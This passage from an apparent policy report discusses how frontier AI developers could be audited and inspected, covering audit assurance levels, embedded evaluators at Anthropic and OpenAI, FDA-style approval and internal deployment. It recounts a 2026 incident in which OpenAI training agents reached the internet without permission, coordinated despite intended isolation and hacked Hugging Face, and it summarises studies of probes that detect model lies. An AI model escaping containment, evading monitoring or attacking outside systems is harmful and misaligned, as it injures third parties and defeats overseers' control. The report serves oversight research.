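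In *AI Export Controls*, Cremean (2025) argues that controls on AI hardware bring limited benefits even if the government runs them efficiently, and may be counterproductive overall. They can reduce American companies' sales and push other countries to develop their own chips. This is a serious objection to withholding chips, because a restricted country has a strong reason to find another supplier, but it applies less to inspection that lets companies buy chips if they accept the checks. However, the controls also show that a government can lose track of chips worth billions of dollars, and an inspection system without a reliable registry would have the same problem.

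### Do the most capable models still need the largest clusters?

Defenders of the compute bottleneck reply that better algorithms help the leading developers too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. If that continued for three years from a starting point of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the largest run would use about 6.3 × 10²⁸. If algorithmic efficiency also tripled each year, reproducing today's capability would then take 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. The leader would use more than 3,000 times as much compute as a developer that did this, and would probably have a much better model.

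Heim made a similar argument in 2023 and added that governments and large companies could use their better models to defend against weaker ones. That would help most where defence is fairly easy, such as fixing a software flaw before an attacker finds it. It is less reassuring if an older model can help someone make a dangerous virus, because the model doesn't become less dangerous when a better one appears.

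The reply also depends on training runs continuing to grow. A 90-day run of 6.3 × 10²⁸ operations would need about 20 million H100s. At the 0.84 kilowatts per H100-equivalent that Epoch AI expects for Colossus 2, they would draw about 17 gigawatts, more than seven times the planned capacity of Microsoft's Wisconsin site. More efficient chips would need less power, and a developer could combine several sites, but a shortage of money or electricity could still slow the leaders while their competitors continued to improve.

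The defenders' claim would be wrong if a developer with a small cluster trained a model that matched the best models of its time, without starting from anyone else's weights or learning from a stronger model. An outsider would have to check the developer's compute records, since companies can exaggerate their efficiency. It would be less direct evidence against the claim if open-weight models almost caught up with the best models while the leading developers still had far more compute.

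Compute could also stop being a useful bottleneck for inspection even if the largest clusters still produced the best models. For instance, evaluators might find that a general-purpose model trained with less than 10²⁵ operations could reliably break into well-defended networks. Inspectors who visited only the largest clusters would miss that model.

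## Can auditors inspect the developers themselves?

An overseer could inspect the companies themselves, because so few can build a frontier model. The Carnegie Endowment counted only five to ten in the United States, and their offices, investors and customers make them much easier to find than a rented cluster. A company's staff may already know whether its newest model can break into other people's networks, because they have its test results and incident reports, as well as models the company has never released. An inspector learns little about this by counting chips.

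The Hugging Face attack is a good argument for letting auditors inspect developers themselves. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every internal use. Apollo Research's business is evaluating models, so it has an interest in wider access. Still, auditors cannot learn how a company responds to an alarm by questioning its model.

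### What happens in an audit

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) present the most detailed plan in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Some of them work for organisations that do this kind of auditing, so the plan is partly the profession's view of its own future. It would give auditors deep access to non-public information.

Suppose a developer claims that it tests every new model for hacking ability before its staff can use it, and that it monitors everything the model does inside the company. The auditor and the company first agree on the scope. If the scope covers only the model about to go on sale, the audit could be accurate and still mislead, because the company may also have research models, unfinished versions and versions for particular customers. The auditor should therefore ask for a list of every model that staff can use.

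The company then gives the auditor access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send questions and read the answers. White-box access lets the auditor inspect all of the model's internals, including its weights, and grey-box access falls between the two. The auditor may also need a version of the model without safeguards, to see what it could do if the safeguards failed. To protect its secrets, the company can require the auditor to work in its offices or on a laptop it controls.

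The auditor next tests the model with its own hacking problems, in an environment that the company can't watch, so the company can't train the model to pass. It also repeats some of the company's tests. If the company has reported 200 test results and 10 are false, an auditor who repeats 30 of the tests at random has about an 81% chance of including at least one with a false result. Neither check helps with a model that the company never put on the list.

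Records can help auditors find such a model. Brundage and colleagues recommend compute accounting, which compares the computing a company had available with the amount its declared work would have used. For example, 32,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% of peak speed can perform about 10²⁶ operations. If the company's declared projects add up to 7 × 10²⁵, the auditor should ask about the other 3 × 10²⁵, which is three times the European threshold for extra duties. The explanation may be innocent, since the gap would disappear if the chips had averaged 28% of peak speed.

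Auditors also interview staff, because written rules don't always describe what people do. An engineer might say that the hacking test takes a week and that managers waive it before a deadline. The auditor can then look for waivers in the records.

The company can correct factual mistakes in the draft report but should not influence the conclusions. Its board and sometimes regulators get the full report, and the public gets a summary or a redacted version. Auditors should state what would make their findings out of date, because the company can give a model a new tool the day after they leave. Brundage and colleagues therefore want automatic checks on things that change quickly, a new review after each major release or serious incident, and occasional deeper reviews of how the company makes decisions.

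### Four levels of assurance

An audit can last three weeks or several years, and readers of the audit report need to know how much confidence it justifies. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor can see | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system through black-box access, and a few internal documents | Deliberate concealment, and any system outside the audit |
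| 2: moderate | Several months, $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of training logs, computing records, and staff from several departments | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years, at several million dollars a year | Every model, all relevant staff and any area of concern | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
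| 4: very high | Continuous, at several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice visits to sites | Completely new ways of cheating |

At the first two levels, the auditor assumes that the company isn't actively lying. Brundage and colleagues think level 1 is achievable now and should be the minimum for frontier AI, with level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say in their summary that levels 3 and 4 are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Later in the paper they are slightly more hopeful about level 3, calling it at least very difficult today, but still consider level 4 infeasible.

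They suggest that level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon. The date for level 4 looks optimistic because level 4 relies on hardware that can prove what it has been doing, and the estimates Ansari cites imply that new security features inside chips would not be widespread before mid-2032. Level 4 is the most important level for treaties because it is the only one meant to satisfy a government that expects the other side to cheat.

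Skilled auditors and companies' cooperation are probably harder to get than money. Auditing ten companies at $5 million each per year would cost $50 million, less than building a single frontier system. The only outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how little access a company may give, even after a serious incident. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

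### How much access does an auditor need?

Developers resist giving auditors access because it can expose trade secrets and private data. Goyal and colleagues tested whether auditors could make up for limited access with more data or computing power. They simulated three kinds of audit. In each, the auditor was a probe, a small neural network trained to spot a particular problem. They varied how much access the probe had to the model's internals, the number of queries and the probe's size, and ran each combination 64 times.

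The fairness audit measured how differently a model treated two groups on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Goyal and colleagues built 1,650 small models for it and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. Deeper access reduced the average error by only 0.01–0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02–0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04–0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because unfair treatment shows up in a model's answers, so an auditor with enough of them can measure it from outside.

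In the second audit, the auditor tried to detect a dishonest developer, who sometimes responded to a query with the model's answer to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by how often it rated a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the answers scored about 0.5 however many queries it had, so an auditor with black-box access can't detect this kind of cheating. As the probe was given more of the model's internals, its average score rose to roughly 0.7.

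The third audit looked for lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. A probe trained on 3,000 examples without access to the model's internals scored 0.90. A probe trained on only 100 examples, but with access to the internal layer nearest the output, scored 0.92. With 3,000 examples and access to that layer, the score was 0.98. Access to layers further from the output added very little for most of the models.

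These results were for a kind of lie that the probe had been trained on. With full access and the most data, probes averaged 0.99 on familiar kinds of lies but only 0.67 on new kinds, and for some kinds more access made the results worse. So even white-box access doesn't give an auditor a reliable way to detect lies.

A company that refuses to show an auditor its model's internals could offer more queries instead. That would be an adequate substitute in a fairness audit, but not where the auditor suspects cheating. However, the first two audits used tiny models, and none of the three tested whether an auditor can judge a company's procedures. Goyal and colleagues also cite an exercise in which a team with the weights and training data found a model's hidden objective, while a team with only black-box access did not.

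### Examiners, paid auditors and public inspectors

Other industries have organised inspections in several ways. In the United States, government examiners are permanently assigned to the largest banks. They read internal papers, question managers and can privately require changes before a problem becomes public. Koonin discusses a recent proposal to supervise frontier AI developers in the same way. Examiners who stay for years learn how a company really works, but outsiders can't easily tell whether they have become too friendly with it. Examiners may also find problems without getting them fixed. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's review.

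Financial auditors are private firms paid by the companies whose accounts they check. A market of private auditors can grow faster than a government agency, but an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. After the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor had approved misleading accounts, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

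Public inspectors work for the government and check the product or the site themselves. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared who does the auditing in nine regulated industries, using American examples for all but online platforms, where they used the European Union. Public bodies do more of the work where:

- an accident could badly harm outsiders;
- experts are unsure about the risks;
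- checking a company's claims is expensive;
- the auditor has to see sensitive information.

In aviation, public bodies help write the tests, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices such as phones, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body mainly checks the auditors. Public bodies are also more involved in industries with only a few large companies, because there are fewer audits to do.

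Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take part directly in the most sensitive tests of AI models, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. Private auditors under public oversight could do more routine work, such as checking a company's risk-management procedures. This is a sensible division, but Stein and colleagues studied how governments have organised auditing, and they say they didn't directly measure its effectiveness.

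They also estimate how many people a public auditor of AI would need. They count about 1,800 government staff who audit aviation, 1,200 who audit medical devices and 40 who audit cybersecurity at nuclear plants. They scale these numbers to an American AI industry with revenue of $25 billion, roughly its size in 2024. The results range from 100–200 people at the medical-device ratio to 1,250–2,000 at the nuclear ratio, so the method is very rough. Still, it is useful to compare their conclusion that a large country might need hundreds of staff with the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

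### The independence problem

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from pollution control. Stein and colleagues cite an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Economists randomly assigned some factories to a system in which a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, the economists chose each factory's auditor, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

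An AI auditor has a harder job than someone who measures smoke, because people disagree about what a safe model is. But the auditor has the same incentive and also depends on the developer for access. A developer could choose not to invite back an auditor who published an embarrassing report.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait for a period before moving between auditing and the industry. At level 3 and above, they say, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. For example, every frontier developer could pay a fee into a common fund, and a public body could choose the auditor. This would remove much of the pressure to please a particular client, but the pool of experts is so small that many auditors would still know the people they were auditing.

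### Could a developer avoid its supervisor?

Koonin finds the bank-examiner proposal thoughtful but doubts it would constrain the companies that matter most, because an AI developer, unlike a bank, could move abroad or publish its models' weights.

Moving is harder for the largest developers than he suggests. They could transfer their legal headquarters quickly, but not a data centre that uses more power than San Diego, and the American government has some control over where they could buy the chips for a new one. Developers also need customers, and the European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based. A company that left California would still have to comply or give up its European sales.

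Publishing the weights is a more credible threat, since it takes minutes and nobody can reverse it. But it would be extremely expensive for a company that makes its money by selling access to the model, because competitors could sell the same model. The threat is more serious from a company that earns most of its money from something else, such as advertising. Publication also doesn't necessarily end a developer's legal duties. The AI Act exempts some open models from some of its rules, but not those that pose a systemic risk.

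Governments could also create something like the dependence that banks have. Brundage and colleagues suggest that public agencies buy only from developers who accept audits, and that government contracts require insurance against AI risks, which would give insurers their own reason to want audits. These measures have little track record in AI and would affect only companies that want government business.

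These replies work for large commercial developers, which also have the most capable models, but not for a foreign government's secret project or a small group that starts from someone else's published weights. Koonin accepts that supervision could make American developers more transparent and accountable, so his disagreement is with people who expect it to control AI development worldwide.

### What exists at the end of 2026

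The table compares the main arrangements. It describes the two California bills as they stood in 2025.

| Arrangement | Who is checked? | By whom? | What access? | What penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU | The European Commission's AI Office, or experts it appoints | Documents, the model and its source code | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
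| California's SB 813 | Developers who volunteer | Private bodies that the attorney general approves | Whatever the private body's plan requires | Loss of the certificate and the legal protection that comes with it |
| California's AB 1405 | AI auditors | A state agency, which would keep a register of them | Information that auditors submit, and complaints about them | Possible removal from the register |
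| White House accord | The companies that signed it | An outside auditor or evaluator | Left to the company and the auditor | None, because it is voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Organisations that each company chooses | Set by private agreements | None in law, beyond ordinary contract claims |

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models. It can demand their technical documents, and it can evaluate a model itself if the documents aren't enough to judge whether the company is complying. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. If it finds a serious problem, it can require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

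A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for violations such as refusing access to its model. But the Act's provisions on evaluating models cover documents and technical access, not examiners who work inside a company and talk to its engineers every day.

American law is much weaker. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues note that it defines these so narrowly that the Hugging Face attack did not have to be reported. SB 813 would encourage audits by giving certified developers some protection from lawsuits over injuries or damage. This could attract companies, but it could also protect a careless developer if the certifying body had low standards. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would set audit requirements for frontier companies.

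A lawsuit can also force a developer to hand over internal records, but usually too late to prevent the harm that prompted it. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders can see and which risks they investigate.

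### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised more than the accord asks for. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let in independent evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise. The evaluators were to have "employee-like access" and work inside the companies as bank examiners work inside banks, but they would have no power to order changes.

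Anthropic first chose Accenture, a consulting firm, and is paying for its work. Tom's Guide reports that the two companies already had a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. This rule is a reasonable minimum, but it wouldn't exclude a business partner such as Accenture.

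The companies and evaluators have also argued over who controls the reports. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic says this isn't true of all its discussions. It says evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI says it removes confidential information but doesn't seek approval of the full text.

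Both companies have an interest in keeping their training methods secret, particularly from an evaluator who may work for a competitor next. But readers may need the same information to judge a risk. Reuters reports that this can lead to arguments about what to remove.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations:

- Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice.
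- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

The access is substantial. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI will let them see selected unreleased models, training data and records of behaviour that its monitoring flagged. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Apollo Research's work resembles a level 2 audit in its length and some of its access, but it covers only four questions. Level 3 differs from the lower levels in letting auditors examine any area of concern, and none of the four organisations appears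 to have that freedom.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. He quotes Apollo Research's terms, which let OpenAI ask it to remove confidential information, even if that information supports a conclusion, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

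That right to explain what is missing at least lets readers see where the company limited the investigation, but it doesn't solve the problem of employees who are afraid to talk. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with employees who contact it without having been approved by OpenAI in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

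In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believe it dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, an employee who has seen colleagues dismissed may tell an evaluator less in an interview, and the evaluator would have no way of knowing what was left out.

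Goodfire's work with OpenAI may well make the models safer, but it is closer to engineering help than to an independent audit. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

The pilots could still set useful precedents for a later law, such as the right to report a refusal. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to prove or disprove a developer's specific safety claims, which would make different companies' reports easier to compare. It also warns that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. So far, neither company has given its evaluators the power to stop a training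 run.

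## Is release the right moment to inspect?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop a company from releasing its product, a power that the evaluators inside OpenAI lack. In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to create modern AI, called for a similar approval system for AI, according to *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026). In December the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, proposed the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a bill that would require independent safety tests before anyone used or deployed dangerous systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones. The group notes that no American federal law requires a risk evaluation before release.

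### Why the gate works for medicines

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call the FDA's method approval regulation. The regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. A new drug goes through roughly these steps:

1. The company tests the drug on animals and gets the FDA's permission to test it on people.
2. Phase I trials check for basic toxicity in healthy volunteers.
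3. Phase II and III trials check whether the drug is safe and effective in patients.
4. The company submits its results, and the FDA decides whether it may market the drug.
5. After approval, the FDA collects reports of side effects. It can demand more trials or withdraw the drug.

The FDA has the most power just before a drug goes on sale, because the company can't earn anything from it until the agency approves it. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) finds that this power drops sharply afterwards. For example, Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had completed only 26 of the 85 further studies they had promised.

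A gate at release would also put the burden of proof on AI developers. An interviewee in Tech Policy Press' *An FDA for AI?* adds that the gate would give the regulator valuable information before the risk spreads, and that the FDA built its expertise this way.

### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

A drug company has to market its product to doctors, who can refuse to prescribe it, and to insurers, who can refuse to pay for it. AI has no such checkpoint, since a developer can put its model online. A legislature could create one, but only for its own market. The regulator would also need funding that is safe from industry influence. The AI Now Institute cites a 2022 estimate that company fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work, and warns that this gives the industry leverage over the agency.

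The FDA also has a clearly defined product. A drug's molecule stays the same, so reports from thousands of patients all concern the same product. An AI model changes whenever someone trains it further or connects it to a new tool, and Carpenter and Ezell see no clear rule for when it becomes a new product. A regulator that required fresh approval after every change could not keep up, but one that ignored small changes could miss something like the $200 of extra training that removed a Meta model's refusals.

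Drug trials measure known harms in large samples. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has about a 95% chance of including at least one case, and doctors would recognize it. Testers can put 3,000 questions to an AI model far more cheaply, but they learn only about the kinds of question they thought to ask. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that American regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better in a test than in real use.

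Approval also depends on a drug's benefits, so regulators accept worse side effects from a cancer drug than from a headache pill. The AI Now Institute complains that AI policy has concentrated on harm and neglected whether the systems work. A hospital can measure whether a summarising tool saves its doctors time, but nobody can add up the benefits of a model that writes poems, contracts and code. The institute concludes that the FDA's methods suit particular applications much better than the general-purpose models they are built on, which supports the defenders of sectoral regulation.

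METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that AI companies typically plan to evaluate their models during training, before deployment and after it. But unlike a drug shelved after failing its trials, an unreleased model can still do harm, because someone could steal its weights or its developer could keep using it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a developer should need approval before a large training run.

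Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approving frontier models may not exist yet, but could develop. The FDA's powers took decades to build. A 1906 law let the government remove bad drugs from sale, but companies did not need approval before selling a drug until the 1930s, and did not have to prove that it was effective until 1962. The science of drug testing improved over the same period, partly because companies needed evidence to get their drugs approved. However, a disaster prompted some of these reforms, and Carpenter and Ezell warn that the worst AI risks might be hard to recover from.

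The FDA comparison also supports checks well before release. A company needs the agency's permission before it first tests a new drug on people, so an AI regulator that closely copied the FDA would oversee the testing of AI models as well as their sale.

### What a gate at release would miss

A model can do harm or help build its successor while only its developer's staff are using it. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often give internal models fewer safeguards and more access. Staff may use a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request, and may let it change the company's code or start training runs. Anthropic's chief executive has said that the company's model, Claude, is "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

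If a regulator examines such a model only at release, the model may already have shaped the next one. The regulator would also have less power than the FDA, because the developer could benefit from its best model without ever selling it.

Kwon and Casper examined four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026.

| Rules | Do they cover internal use? | What would the regulator learn about it? |
|---|---|---|
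| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models | Probably, because the Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use" | A general description of the company's safety procedures, and reports of serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, but it doesn't define the "extensive" use that requires a review | Confidential summaries every quarter, and critical incidents, usually within 15 days |
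| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, with the same undefined term | Confidential summaries every quarter, critical incidents, usually within 72 hours, and a register of developers |
| The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill | Partly, because developers must provide materials on request, but its ban on deployment applies only outside the company | Code, training data and weights, if the Department of Energy knows to ask for them |

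The uncertainty about scope affects what companies do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with SB 53 and the AI Act, covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally "and in some cases internally".

Kwon and Casper also find that the rules suit finished products better than models that change every day. Under the European code and both state laws, the company largely decides which changes matter enough to report. Suppose it reports only changes that raise a model's score on a hacking test by at least 10%. If training raises the score by 2% a week, no weekly change is large enough to report, but after 13 weeks the score is 29% higher.

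Regulators still depend on what companies tell them. Customers and researchers can find faults in a released model, but they never see an internal one. Kwon and Casper point out that a regulator can't demand documents from a developer it doesn't know about. This is a smaller problem for frontier AI than they suggest, because there are so few developers. But a regulator could know every developer and be unaware of a particular internal model. Neither state law provides an independent way to check the quarterly summaries.

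### What happened during testing in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face shows how much can go wrong before release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main model involved was a research model for internal use, from training runs that the company never meant to lead to a public release.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | OpenAI staff notice that agents in training have reached the internet without permission |
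| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after an outage, but its leaders don't realise how much the agents have been communicating |
| 8 July | Hacking tests start again after repairs |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert flags unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

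*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were communicating with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face. They also gained control of part of OpenAI's research network, although OpenAI says this didn't affect its customers' data.

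OpenAI locked away the research model's weights and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published its account on 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Models that Anthropic was testing also reached outside systems without permission in 2026.

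Approval before release would not have covered OpenAI's research model, and could lead to more incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were at the time doing one of the hacking tests that OpenAI runs partly to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. A regulator would probably demand similar tests, so a safe approval process would need rules for the tests themselves, as drug regulation does.

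The period investigated also began too late to explain the agents' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked the outside researchers to look only at 7–13 July. They therefore didn't examine the training in May and June, when the warning signs first appeared. METR has since called for independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs cause such behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

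### Three times to inspect

| When? | What could an inspector know? | What could an overseer still stop? | What might this have achieved at OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | The planned computing, data, security and monitoring, but not what the model will be able to do | The whole run, before the developer pays for it | It might have exposed gaps in the monitoring of tests |
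| At intervals during training and internal use | How the current version behaves, what the logs show and what worries the staff | The rest of the run, and the model's use in building its successor | It might have revealed the warning signs of late May, about six weeks before the attack |
| Before release | The abilities and safeguards of the nearly finished product | Sale to customers or publication of the weights | Nothing for the main model, because OpenAI didn't plan to release it |

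An overseer can sometimes act after release too, if the developer has kept the weights. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Anthropic halted access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 because of American export controls, and restored it on 1 July. But customers had already been using the models before the halt.

Periodic checks would have helped most at OpenAI, but their frequency matters. The first unauthorised internet access, on 26 May, came 46 days before the break-in on 11 July. An inspector who visited on a random day each quarter would have had about a 50% chance of arriving in that period, and one who visited monthly would certainly have done so.

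The inspector would also have needed to see the right evidence. Some OpenAI staff knew about the internet access in May, but the leaders who handled the July investigation didn't understand the wider problem. They could have left it out of a quarterly summary for a regulator without being dishonest. An inspector who read the logs or interviewed the staff would have had a better chance of finding it.

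As an alternative to fixed dates, Kwon and Casper suggest a check whenever a company starts to rely on a model for important work, connects it to sensitive systems or reduces its safeguards. This would target risky uses well, but the regulator would depend on the company to report them. A threshold for the total computing a model uses inside the company would be easier to verify, but it could catch a harmless model that writes a lot of routine code and miss a dangerous one that uses little computing.

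Even monthly inspections are too infrequent to interrupt an attack. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying this attack. The company now expects staff who receive the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An inspector could check that the monitoring covers every model and that staff follow the rule.

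### Safety cases before training continues

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries have used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that AI developers could use them to justify developing a model as well as deploying it.

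For example, a developer might argue that its training run is safe because the agents can't reach the internet, and support this with security test results. The inspector can then look for flaws in the tests, which is easier than listing everything the model might do.

OpenAI had tested the isolation of its agents before the July attack, but the agents found unknown weaknesses. A safety case written in April could have been honest and persuasive but still wrong. If OpenAI had needed to renew the case in June, however, someone should have had to explain why agents had already reached the internet. Requiring developers to justify continuing a run could be more useful than a single approval at the start, provided that the people who write the case know what other staff have seen.

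### The case against checking earlier

Nobody knows a model's abilities before training, so an inspector at that stage might delay a harmless model because its training run is large, or approve a dangerous one because the plans look ordinary. Inspections would also slow harmless research. If chips rent for $2 an hour each, a two-week halt to a run on 160,000 chips would waste about $108 million of computing, unless the developer found other work for the chips.

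In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) doubts that the rules could be clear enough. He thinks an AI catastrophe is fairly unlikely and prefers to apply existing laws within each sector. He asks whether a ban on self-improving AI would cover a coding agent that improves a company's training software, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. He finds it more practical, at least in principle, to require developers to evaluate internal models before using them to build successors, but he asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model met them.

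These objections apply most to inspectors who try to predict a model's abilities before training. They matter less if the inspector checks whether the developer can contain and monitor the model, and who can stop the run, because these precautions are useful whatever the model does. Similarly, American inspectors visit a laboratory before it starts work with anthrax, without trying to predict what each experiment will find. The inspection would still take time and money, so it makes sense only for large runs or for models with access to sensitive systems.

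Anthropic has proposed a law that would rarely interrupt harmless work. The News International reports that the draft bill would let independent evaluators examine developers and would require any imminent threat to be reported to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Only a federal judge could then suspend the model. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or severe injury of more than 50 people.

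Under this bill, the government would have to prove that a model was dangerous, whereas a drug company has to prove that its product is safe. The process could also be too slow. At OpenAI, only about three days passed between the restart of the hacking tests and the break-in at Hugging Face. An evaluator who spotted the danger on the first day could have met the 72-hour reporting deadline and still been too late for a judge to prevent the attack.

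## Could inspections reach projects in other countries?

A federal judge acting under Anthropic's draft bill could suspend a model in California but not one in Hangzhou. Inspectors need a government's permission to visit a project in its territory. They then have to check that the declared projects are what the government claims and find out whether it has hidden any others.

In Iraq, IAEA inspectors found the declared nuclear material in order and missed the secret programme. A similar failure could undermine an agreement on AI. Suppose the United States and China agree not to train any model with more than 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and each lets the other inspect every data centre it has declared. If either can train a larger model at an undeclared site, the inspections show only that the declared sites comply. The other government then has to guess whether it is falling behind, and may start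 its own secret project to be safe. Inspections at a bottleneck therefore constrain a government only if its secret projects also have to pass through that bottleneck and outsiders can tell when they do.

### An agency that hears about training runs in advance

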